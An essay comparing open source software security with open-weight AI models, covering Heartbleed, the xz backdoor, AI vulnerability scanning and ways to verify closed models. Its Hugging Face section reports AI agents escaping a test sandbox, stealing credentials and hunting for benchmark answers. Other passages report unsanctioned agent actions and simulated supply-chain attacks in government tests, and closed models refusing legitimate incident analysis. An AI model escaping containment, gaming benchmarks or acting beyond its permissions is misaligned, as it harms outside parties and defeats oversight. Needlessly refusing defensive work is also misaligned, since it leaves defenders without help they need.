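In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, an open source library that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL let a visitor's computer check that a connection was still alive by sending a short message and stating its length, and the server would send the message back. The library did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive those characters plus whatever was next to them in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the secret key that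 protected the whole site.

The faulty OpenSSL code had been public for two years. One of the project's developers had reviewed it before accepting it but missed the problem. The project had a single full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the richest companies in the world depended on it. Any of these companies could have paid someone to read the code, but they could all assume that another company had done so.

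Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, eventually found the flaw independently. Mehta was auditing the source code, while the Codenomicon engineers were improving a tool that tests software from outside, which they could equally have used on a closed product.

The fix was a short length check, so the bug was shallow in Raymond's sense once someone competent looked. Heartbleed therefore counts against the assumption that people will look, but not against the claim that looking helps. Openness did help afterwards, when technology companies set up a fund for neglected projects like OpenSSL, and OpenBSD's developers copied the code and began cleaning it up as a separate library, LibreSSL. The developers didn't need anyone's permission, whereas customers of a closed product with the same flaw would have had to rely on its owner.

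### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed was an accident, but ten years later someone used a project's openness to attack it on purpose. xz is a set of open source tools for compressing files, and in 2024 it was part of most versions of Linux. One unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, had looked after it for years. Starting in 2021, an account named Jia Tan sent in useful improvements. Other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control, which he did.

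In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor. It would have let anyone with the right secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. Most of the malicious code was disguised as sample files for testing compression. The script that activated it was in the packages people downloaded but not in the public repository, so a volunteer who read every line there would not have seen the whole attack.

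Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and announced the backdoor on 29 March. The backdoor had reached only test versions and a few frequently updated editions of Linux.

Freund had no role in xz and wasn't reviewing it. He noticed odd behaviour, which he could also have seen in a closed program. But because he could examine the code and the packages himself, he was able to explain the cause and warn everyone without first persuading a company to investigate. This is close to what Raymond described, including the role of luck. A more efficient backdoor might not have slowed anything down enough for Freund to notice.

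Closed code doesn't prevent this kind of attack. In 2020, hackers inserted a backdoor into updates of Orion, a closed network-management product from the company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, discovered the backdoor roughly nine months later. The SolarWinds hackers had to break into the company, while Jia Tan gained access by patiently helping with the project. Two cases are too few to tell which route usually works better, and the most successful backdoors may still be undiscovered.

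Attackers have kept trying this route, and have compromised the popular open source packages LiteLLM and Axios. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) recounts that by April 2026, after those attacks, some programmers were arguing for replacing outside packages with code written by AI.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

A shortage of competent reviewers explains Heartbleed, but that shortage is now much less severe because AI can do much of the reading. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also uses the model to search open source projects.

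By 22 May the model had scanned more than 1,000 open source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. Many of these projects had been public for years, and some were famous for their security. One flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website.

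Repairs came much more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75 of the about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Most of the reports were recent, and Anthropic said it had probably missed some unannounced patches. It also said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

Later figures cover flaws of every severity, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier 75 and 530. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the corresponding totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

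| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Not all of these flaws are dangerous or even real. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 of the November reports without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. Some totals fell in November because Anthropic had found many duplicates among its own reports, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

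VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical and counts only 217 fixes, rather than 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 217 are the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public list, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released fix. It also notes that Anthropic's figure of 94% for findings that proved real covers only the 17% that outside firms reviewed. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model that found these ones, so both have a commercial interest in which numbers they use.

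VulnCheck could identify 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had found, and knew of only two that had been used in attacks. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to criminals, or the projects may have fixed them before criminals could use them.

curl, a tool for transferring data, illustrates the burden on maintainers. It runs in an enormous number of devices but has one full-time employee. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), says in *Open Source Security in spite of AI* that most open source projects have just one maintainer. curl had fixed more than 100 problems that AI tools found, but it stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after receiving many false AI-written reports, some describing functions that didn't exist. Better models have not ended the problem. VulnCheck says that of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, curl rejected 19 as not being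 security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

Torvalds thought that finding a bug was harder than understanding and fixing it. For many projects, AI has now made finding bugs the easier task, and publishing the source does little to help with understanding and fixing them. In one comparison from Anthropic, companies that used its commercial scanning tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own code, while open source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough, since it involves different models and doesn't break down the flaws by severity, and it also advertises a product. But the explanation is plausible, because a company can order its staff to put fixes ahead of all other work, which nobody can order volunteers to do.

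Money can narrow the gap. Glasswing began with $4 million in donations for open source security, and Anthropic promised free access to the model (Zemlin, 2026, *Introducing Project Glasswing*). Red Hat, which sells support for open source software, had repaired 400 flaws through its Lightwell project by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). Customers of a closed product couldn't organise repairs this way. After a run of flaws in the programming language PHP, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argued that shared software needs sustained investment because fixing the latest flaws is only a beginning.

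These numbers don't show that open source has more flaws than closed software. Anthropic's roughly 50 partner organisations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software within about a month. Nobody has published how much code they searched, so the two kinds of software can't be compared by flaws per line.

### Cal.com closes its code

In April 2026, Cal.com, which makes software for scheduling meetings, stopped publishing its code after five years. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet compares open source to handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He argues that exploiting a program used to take a skilled person a long time, but now anyone can point an AI at public code and have it search systematically for flaws. His example is a 27-year-old flaw that AI found in BSD, the family of operating systems that includes OpenBSD. The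 company still publishes a version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, but has rewritten core parts of its commercial product, including how users log in.

Pumfleet's argument is stronger than the usual case for secrecy. Cal.com's staff can run the same AI tools on the full source code, so closing it slows attackers without slowing the company's own testing. Anderson's two effects don't cancel in this case, so open code is as secure only if openness brings enough extra testing to offset the help it gives attackers.

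One reply is that secrecy no longer slows attackers that much. Discourse, which makes open source forum software, answered Cal.com within days, pointing out that AI can also search compiled programs and probe a service from outside (Discourse, 2026). Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can reverse-engineer closed software to find ways of attacking it. If AI reduces the handicap of lacking source code from a factor of 5 to 1.5, openness needs to bring only 50% more useful testing to make software more secure.

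This reply works best for programs that people install on their own computers. Cal.com runs its product on its own servers, and attackers never receive the code there, even in compiled form. As Discourse points out, web applications do send a lot of code to each visitor's browser and reveal more through their behaviour, but the parts that check permissions and guard customers' data mostly stay on the server. Cal.com may therefore keep more of the benefit of secrecy than a company that sells desktop software. However, years of its old code are already public, so any part it hasn't rewritten is not secret.

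A second reply is that the users of an open source library can pool what they spend on finding its flaws, a point Willison (2026) also emphasises. Breunig concludes that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers do, because AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress on a simulated network attack as testers spent more on it, up to $12,500 per attempt. Discourse puts the retail price of one full scan of its code at about $2,000. If 500 companies rely on a library and each pays for a scan at that price, the library gets $1 million worth of scans, far more than most of those companies would spend on a private replacement.

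Two scans with the same model will partly find the same things, so the real benefit is smaller. But Pumfleet says each AI security product he has seen finds different flaws, which makes it hard to know what is secure. That variety is an advantage for a shared library. There are two larger difficulties. Each company can wait for the others to pay, as they did before Heartbleed. A widely used library is also worth more to attackers, as Breunig concedes. Sharing also helps less with a product like Cal.com's, because fewer outside companies build software on it.

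Discourse can at least show that its approach is practical. It reports that one monthly release fixed 50 security issues found by AI scans. To spare its staff false alarms, it has an AI agent demonstrate each suspected flaw on a working copy of the software before a person looks at it. It can then update every forum it hosts within hours. Discourse says it has seen no sign in 13 years that public code made it less secure, but it has no closed version of its software to compare with. Most of what it describes, including the scans, demonstrations and quick updates, would work just as well on private code.

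Discourse also suspects that companies close their code mainly to keep competitors from copying it, and then call it a security decision. Cal.com may have had this motive, but its announcement doesn't show it. Discourse has a commercial interest too, since open code is part of what it offers customers.

### Is open source "demonstrably safer"?

Nobody has shown that open source software in general is more secure. The differences Schryen found favor open source, but they could be due to chance or to Microsoft alone. The vendors Project Zero found fastest and slowest to fix bugs differ in much more than whether they publish their code. The claim that publishing code makes software less safe has no better support.

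For a convincing test, researchers would need to search open and closed programs for flaws with equal effort. They could choose matched pairs of programs, give the same AI model the source code and the same budget for each, and have independent experts confirm the serious flaws it finds. They could then compare the number of confirmed flaws per million lines. They would also need to record how long each vendor takes to deliver a fix. Until recently, this experiment would have required a great many experts. The companies in Project Glasswing have already done much of the searching of closed code, but they would have to publish the results in a comparable form.

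The evidence does support the narrower claim that public code lets outsiders find flaws, fix them and take over the project if the owner won't fix them. Outsiders did at least one of these things successfully in OpenBSD, OpenSSL and xz. How much safer this makes a program depends on whether capable people examine the code and whether someone has time to turn their findings into patches that reach users.

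## Where does the comparison between open source software and open weights hold, and where does it fail?

To repair the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, someone had to notice it, trace it to a missing length check and write the check. OpenSSL's developers then had to accept the change, and website operators had to install it. Because the code was public, outsiders could do the first three steps without the developers' help. Published weights make AI safer in the same way only if outsiders can take similar steps with a model.

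### Finding a fault and tracing its cause

Outsiders are good at finding faults in open-weight models. Government testers and security companies needed only the weights to learn that Z.ai's models would help with long hacking tasks. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) largely accept this part of the comparison. They write that anyone can probe a published model for bias or harmful advice, while outsiders often have to trust a closed developer's claims.

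People agree less about what counts as a fault in a model than in software, though. If OpenSSL leaks passwords, that is clearly a fault, but a model's willingness to discuss attack code helps both criminals and the security teams trying to stop them.

Tracing a fault to its cause is harder. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve", perhaps because its training data included a lot of formal Nigerian English. Outsiders who have only the weights can do little more than guess. The researchers who traced emergent misalignment to a direction in a model's activations got further, but they already knew the cause because they had produced the misbehaviour themselves by fine-tuning models on bad advice.

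A fully open model such as Olmo makes this easier. Outsiders could search its training data for "delve", see what kinds of documents contain it, and check the intermediate versions to see when the habit began. To show that those documents caused the habit, they would still have to train a model without them, although a small model might be enough.

### Writing a repair

Open source projects improve through pull requests and forks. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge. Intel and AMD, for example, regularly contribute code that makes Linux work well on their chips. A fork is a version that is developed separately from the original, as LibreSSL was after Heartbleed.

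Nobel and colleagues argue that open weights don't let outsiders confidently propose improvements to a model or build an independent successor. Outsiders would need to predict how a change will affect the model, which Nobel and colleagues think requires the training data. Fine-tuning, in their view, only adjusts the existing model. They compare a finished model to a cake, which nobody can take apart to recover the exact recipe. Even a brilliant engineer outside Meta, they say, could not have used Llama 2 to build the next leading model.

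GLM-5.3's results suggest that they underestimated what further training can do. Z.ai said the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to the analysis *GLM-5.3*. A base model has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, and post-training is all the training that follows. Z.ai's post-training included practice on hacking tasks in controlled environments, Axios reported. In the Japanese government's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 52% for writing attack code, up from 21% for GLM-5.2.

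GLM-5.2's weights were already public under a permissive licence, so an outsider with enough money could have attempted something similar. Z.ai had the advantage of knowing its own data and methods, and nobody has shown that an outsider would have done as well. But large improvements clearly don't require repeating the original training. This only partly helps the safety argument, because the improvement included a dangerous ability.

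A commenter on LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), a page on a Linux news site, compared weights to a compiled program and training data to its source code. Weights are easier to repair than a compiled program, though, because people can change a model's behaviour with examples and without understanding its inner workings. Small repairs may need very little training. OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a model that fine-tuning had made misaligned.

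Nobel and colleagues are more convincing when they say that outsiders can't make such changes *confidently*. A programmer who adds a length check to OpenSSL can see which part of the program it affects. But fine-tuning may change how a model answers questions unrelated to the repair, and even harmless training data can weaken its refusals, so anyone who repairs a model this way has to test the whole model again.

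Fully open releases also allow repairs at an earlier stage. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on biological risks, describes a study that added documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training data. This reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and part of the benefit remained after later training. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of training produced most of the effect.

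An outsider could try this on a model if its developer had published a version saved before that last tenth of training, along with the remaining data and the training code. It would still be expensive for a large model, since repeating a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's training would cost roughly $6 million. The original study was also fairly small, so the method may not work as well on larger models.

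### Getting the repair accepted and installed

A maintainer of open source software can read a short code change and decide whether it makes sense, but a model's developer can't judge an outsider's fine-tuned weights by reading them. If two outsiders each fix a different fault, merging their changes may undo one of the fixes or cause a new problem. Outsiders' test questions and training examples will probably be more useful to the developer, which can add them to its own training.

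The software around the weights is easier to improve than the weights themselves. An outside engineer worked with Moonshot to repair Kimi K2's chat template. This was ordinary open source work, and everyone who used the new template benefited.

Users who download a model's weights also have to install any repair themselves, whereas many programs update automatically and a company that hosts a closed model can replace it for all its customers at once. Installing a repair may mean downloading terabytes of new weights and then redoing any fine-tuning. Nobel and colleagues point out that anyone who maintains a modified model has to repeat this work whenever the original developer releases a better one.

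According to AISI, one benefit of open weights is that they give people a dependable base that providers can't alter or retire. A laboratory that has spent months validating a model for medical research would value this stability. But it also means that a fault stays in every copy until the holder of that copy chooses to replace it.

### Who is harmed, and who wants the fix

The most important difference is who a flaw harms. A flaw in OpenSSL endangers the websites that use it and their customers, so the people running those sites have a strong reason to install the patch, even if some are slow. A model that gives good advice on making weapons endangers people who have never used it, and anyone who wants that advice will keep the old copy because they have no reason to install a repaired one.

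Software can endanger third parties too. Criminals take over unpatched computers to attack other people, and open source hacking tools help both security testers and thieves. Those tools are a closer comparison for a capable AI model than OpenSSL is, because a hacking tool or a model can do harm while working exactly as its user wants.

A developer can't solve this problem by withdrawing weights it has already published. According to AISI, the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor for misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge and control who has access.

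An extension of Anderson's formula illustrates the difference. In his idealised model, attackers find flaws in a program at a rate of about K/t after t hours of testing. Suppose that people test the program for another s hours after release and that its developers fix every flaw they find. The rate for the current version falls to K/(t + s), while an old copy stays at K/t. If a share u of users update, the average rate is

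u × K/(t + s) + (1 − u) × K/t

With K = 1, t = 10,000 and s = 90,000, attackers find a flaw about once in 100,000 hours in the current version and once in 10,000 hours in the old copy. If nine in ten users update, the average across all users is about once in 53,000 hours, so the average user is more than five times as safe as at release.

The average hardly matters for misuse, because someone who wants a model with weak safeguards can choose the old version, whose rate is still K/t however many other people have updated. Later testing may even help this person by publicising ways around the safeguards. The formula also understates the risk from models, because it assumes that attackers have to search for flaws, when someone who has the weights can often remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

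An old copy of a model can still become less dangerous if circumstances change. For example, a model that is good at attacking a certain browser is less useful to criminals once people have patched the flaws it can find. If nobody can repair the misuser's copy, defenders have to protect its possible targets instead, and how well they can do that varies greatly by type of attack.

### Unintended and intended harm

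Zuckerberg made a related distinction in his 2024 essay, applying the lesson of open source software to unintended harm, TIME reported. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* quotes his view that unintended harm "covers the majority of concerns people have around AI". He counted people losing control of an AI system as a possible unintended harm, Transformer noted.

The comparison with open source is strongest when users can fix problems themselves. Nobel and colleagues mention that AT&T and Goldman Sachs used Llama for tasks such as customer service and document review. If outside researchers found that the model gave customers with foreign names worse answers, those companies could fine-tune their own copies to fix it without waiting for Meta, much as OpenBSD's developers could fix OpenSSL's code on their own.

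The comparison with open source software fits loss of control less well. Researchers may find a model's dangerous tendencies sooner if they have its weights, and most people who run the model would want to know about them. But as with misuse, most operators' caution wouldn't protect everyone else. If the model could do serious damage, a few careless operators who ignored the warning might be enough to cause it.

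Zuckerberg made a different argument about intentional harm. He expected that if everyone had similar models, governments and large companies would be able to use AI to keep less sophisticated misusers in check because they had more computing power. The security record of open source software does little to support this argument, which doesn't depend on people finding bugs by reading public code.

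Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objected in TIME that some large actors are authoritarian governments. He also said that AI-powered attacks would be much more dangerous for poor countries with weak institutions. Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group Control AI, replied that an attacker has to be lucky only once. Zuckerberg's argument is plausible for spam or hacking, where defenders can use extra computing power to examine more messages and code. It is weaker for threats that defenders can't stop with computing power alone.

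Zuckerberg has since become more selective. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2026 the company said it would resume publishing some weights, starting with Muse Glimmer. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. Such a review process is hard to reconcile with the idea that openness is always safer.

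### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best recent example of an open model helping defenders comes from Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems. They used a malicious dataset to run their own code on one of the company's machines, stole passwords and other credentials, and moved into several groups of servers. The company's records of the attack listed more than 17,000 events.

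According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried using leading closed models, through APIs, to help reconstruct what had happened, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained large numbers of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused a large part of the work.

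Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It says that the AI-assisted analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that none of the stolen credentials in the records left its systems. With a closed model, the staff would have had to send those records to another company, even if the model had not refused the task.

GLM-5.2 was useful here because it would handle attack code, which the US government's testers had counted as a weakness. In an open letter that Microsoft published, the industry argues that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers'. In this case the defenders managed with a less capable model. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6 from February, and the attackers were stronger models. Reading the records of an attack is probably easier than carrying one out.

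As Hugging Face itself says, the incident doesn't show that companies should remove filters from closed models. Hugging Face has a business interest in open weights and signed the open letter. Registration could have solved part of the problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable hacking models to organisations that register, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But a company that discovers a break-in over a weekend may not have time to apply. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

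The attackers were OpenAI's own models. Forlini reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, and that they had escaped from a restricted test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a program called Artifactory. They were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a hacking benchmark, and they also got into accounts on other services. Reuters reported that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

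Keeping the weights private therefore didn't prevent the models from harming outsiders, and the developer apparently didn't know about the harm for several days. This supports the letter's warning that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, although in this case an outsider did detect the results. But OpenAI was still able to deactivate and encrypt the prototype and stop its own researchers from using it. If the weights had been public, this wouldn't have affected anyone else's copy.

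### When attackers gain more than defenders

Dario Amodei answered the open letter a few days after it appeared, in a reply that Anthropic published in July 2026. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights. But he rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

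His example is biology, where he worries that sufficiently capable models may help people quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, he says, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines. A defender with the same model as the attacker would still have to run trials, build factories and vaccinate millions of people.

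Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because of several facts about software that may not be true of AI. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text-writing model whose full weights OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics of that decision had borrowed arguments from computer security, such as the claim that secrecy doesn't work.

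Like Swire, they weighed how much publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. The benefit to defenders depends heavily on whether a good solution exists and how easily it can be spread. The table compares three threats on these two points, including a method, published in 2003, for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys.

| | Software flaw | Master-key locks | New virus |
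|---|---|---|---|
| Can defenders make a good fix? | Usually, within weeks | Only by giving up master keys | Sometimes, but HIV still has no vaccine |
| How does it reach people? | Often by automatic update | Someone replaces the locks in each building | Through production and vaccination that may take years |

Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. They also observed that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the information but couldn't have discovered it. A government with a large weapons programme may not need the information, and a novice may not be able to use it. A capable AI model may widen the group that benefits, because it can explain its own advice and answer follow-up questions. That would make published weights more dangerous than a scientific paper containing the same facts.

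Amodei's example is still a worry about what future models could do. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, which suggests that an attacker needs more than knowledge of viruses. But that test was in August 2025, and stronger models are now available. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't affect how long vaccines take to produce.

He proposes that governments settle the matter by requiring tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Such tests can help show whether a model would make an attack easier, but his argument depends just as much on how quickly a country could detect an outbreak or distribute a vaccine. Model tests can't measure that, so a government would also have to assess its own defences.

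Hacking is more balanced between attackers and defenders. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios reported that it came behind both on ExploitBench, a test of writing software attacks. Software flaws are easier to fix than most threats, and defenders can use a model's skill at finding them to repair their own software. But by November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic's scanning project had reported to them.

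### Recall and single points of failure

The open letter argues that relying on a few closed models creates a different risk, because each becomes a single point of failure. A problem at one company then affects everyone who depends on its model. An episode in June 2026 shows how this can happen.

The US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that Anthropic concluded it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The company announced the shutdown the day the order arrived. The government feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government relaxed the restrictions about two weeks later.

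For people whose work depended on Fable 5, this was the failure the letter describes. They lost the model without notice, though they had done nothing wrong. Someone running GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published the same month, could have kept using it no matter what a government ordered Z.ai to do.

But the episode also shows that a closed model can be recalled. If the government had been right that Fable 5 was dangerous, switching it off would have prevented further harm. Anthropic disagreed. It said the evidence concerned a narrow way around the safeguards, and that the flaws found this way were minor and could also be found with other public models. If the weights had been published, no government could have recalled the model, whether or not it was dangerous.

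Closed weights can also be stolen. Zuckerberg argued that most technology companies couldn't stop China from stealing theirs, so keeping models closed would mainly deprive universities and small businesses of access. Miotti replied that Zuckerberg's solution was "to just give it to them for free". A thief who keeps stolen weights private may be more dangerous than a government using a public model alongside many others, because defenders can't study weights they don't have. But publishing the weights makes them available to criminals as well as to that government.

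Open weights remove some single points of failure but not others. If 1,000 companies run the same open-weight model on their own servers, a power cut at one doesn't affect the others. But a prompt that makes one copy reveal confidential data will probably work on the rest, and each company has to repair its own copy. The best protection against shared flaws is to use several different models. Open weights help if they lead more developers to build different models, but not if everyone downloads the same one.

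### How much risk does a release add?

According to *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*, Zuckerberg wanted people to ask whether a model helps someone do more harm than they could with information they can quickly find online. OpenAI tried to assess this additional risk, called marginal risk, for gpt-oss.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed a method for estimating how much risk publishing a model's weights adds. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the method in six steps. The assessor specifies the threat, then examines how serious it would be without open models and what defences already exist. The assessor then gathers evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add and estimates how hard that added risk would be to defend against. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions.

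An early dispute about biological weapons shows why it matters to compare language models with the internet. Stanford HAI describes an MIT study that measured what people could learn about such weapons from language models but didn't compare it with what they could learn from the internet. Later studies by the research institute RAND and by OpenAI made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet. Those results were useful evidence about the models of the time, but we can infer little from them about what a model from late 2026 would add.

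The answer also depends on which model the assessor uses for comparison. Tse and colleagues say that a release adds very little risk if its capabilities are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Fable 5 could already match GLM-5.3's hacking ability. But Fable 5's safeguards are much harder to get past, so for a criminal the relevant comparison was with the best model they could already download and use freely. The Japanese test found that GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

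Small additions to attackers' abilities can also accumulate, as OpenAI's researchers warned. If each of ten releases improved those abilities by 10% over the one before, the total increase would be about 160%. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to disregard the possibility that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make.

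That question is useful for a government or an international agreement, but harder for a single company to act on. The benefit of keeping weights private depends on how many other developers do the same. If Z.ai is going to publish a similar model next month anyway, an American developer that keeps its weights private may lose customers and prevent very little harm.

The comparison can also go out of date, for example if fine-tuning makes a published model more dangerous. Tse and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events would require a developer to repeat the comparison. The developer can't recall weights it has already published, but it can use the result to decide on its next release.

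Delay can reduce the added risk if defenders use the time well. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a period in which defenders can prepare. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety grows.

Z.ai gave selected partners access to GLM-5.3 first, as Baptista and Chen reported, and delayed the wider release by two weeks. Even Linux developers, the fastest in Project Zero's records, took longer than that to fix a flaw, averaging 25 days.

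## Can claims about closed models be verified without publishing the weights?

A developer that keeps its weights private can still let outsiders check its claims, but it has to decide who gets access and how much to show them. Anthropic faced this problem with Project Glasswing, which used Mythos Preview to search for software flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that the company had reported many flaws but refused to release details and "just says 'trust us'". He found the data suspicious because so few of the flaws had patches.

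In the progress report he was criticising, Anthropic had explained why it withheld details. Researchers who find a flaw usually wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes out sooner, so that users have time to update. Anthropic said that publishing its partners' findings in full would put users at risk, so it gave totals and a few examples, and promised much more once the patches were in wide use.

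That is a good reason to withhold the flaws, but not the amount of code that the partners searched. Readers need that figure to interpret the totals, and it wouldn't help an attacker. Schneier also lacked this unpublished data when he wrote that Mythos is not better than other models at finding flaws, and a reader replied that he couldn't know that without it.

Anyone could run the comparison if Anthropic published the weights, but criminals could then use the model before the patches were ready. A partial solution is to publish a hash of each flaw report on the day someone writes it, and the report itself after the patch. Once the report is out, readers can recalculate the hash to confirm that the company had the finding on that date and hasn't changed it since. Until then, they can't judge whether the flaw was serious.

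The table compares five ways to check a closed model while its weights stay private.

| Method | Who gets access, and to what | Who chooses the tester | What the tester may publish | Can someone else repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Officials, usually through an API, sometimes with safeguards off | The government, if the company agrees or the law compels it | Its findings, without confidential details | Only a body with similar access |
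| Contracted evaluation | An outside firm or non-profit, through an API or inside the company | Usually the company | Whatever the contract allows | Only another evaluator the company admits |
| Researcher programme | Approved researchers, through an API | The company | Usually the full results | Other approved researchers, until the model retires |
| Secure inspection | Vetted inspectors, who can use the weights but not remove them | Depends on the agreement or law | Results that pass a confidentiality check | Another team, if the facility admits it |
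| Cryptographic proof | Anyone, who receives answers and proofs | Nobody has to | Everything | Anyone can recheck a proof, but only the developer can make new ones |

### Government institutes

The British institute AISI tests leading AI systems before and after release, according to the UK government, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI released its findings six days later and that security experts cited them widely. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute when he was prime minister, told the paper that companies can't be left to assess their own work.

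AISI sells nothing to the developers and has published results unfavourable to them. In September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks target software that other programs depend on.

But British testing is voluntary. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this system in August but declined to rule out legislation. While testing remains voluntary, a developer that dislikes AISI's results can withhold its next model from the institute, which gives AISI some reason to stay on good terms with developers.

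Deep access also makes testing more dangerous. In 122 test runs over four days in July, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the actions reached real systems. AISI found no resulting harm and has since changed its security. According to eWeek, the risk came from internet access, tools, credentials and reduced safeguards. Testers need some of these to learn what a model can do, so a government that wants good tests needs a laboratory that can contain them.

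### Evaluators inside a company

Evaluators who work with a company may get far more than API access, but the terms vary widely. METR, which reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, has worked with Anthropic under several sets of terms. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR saw some non-public material and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

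Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They could assess the report's reasoning but could not verify the facts behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

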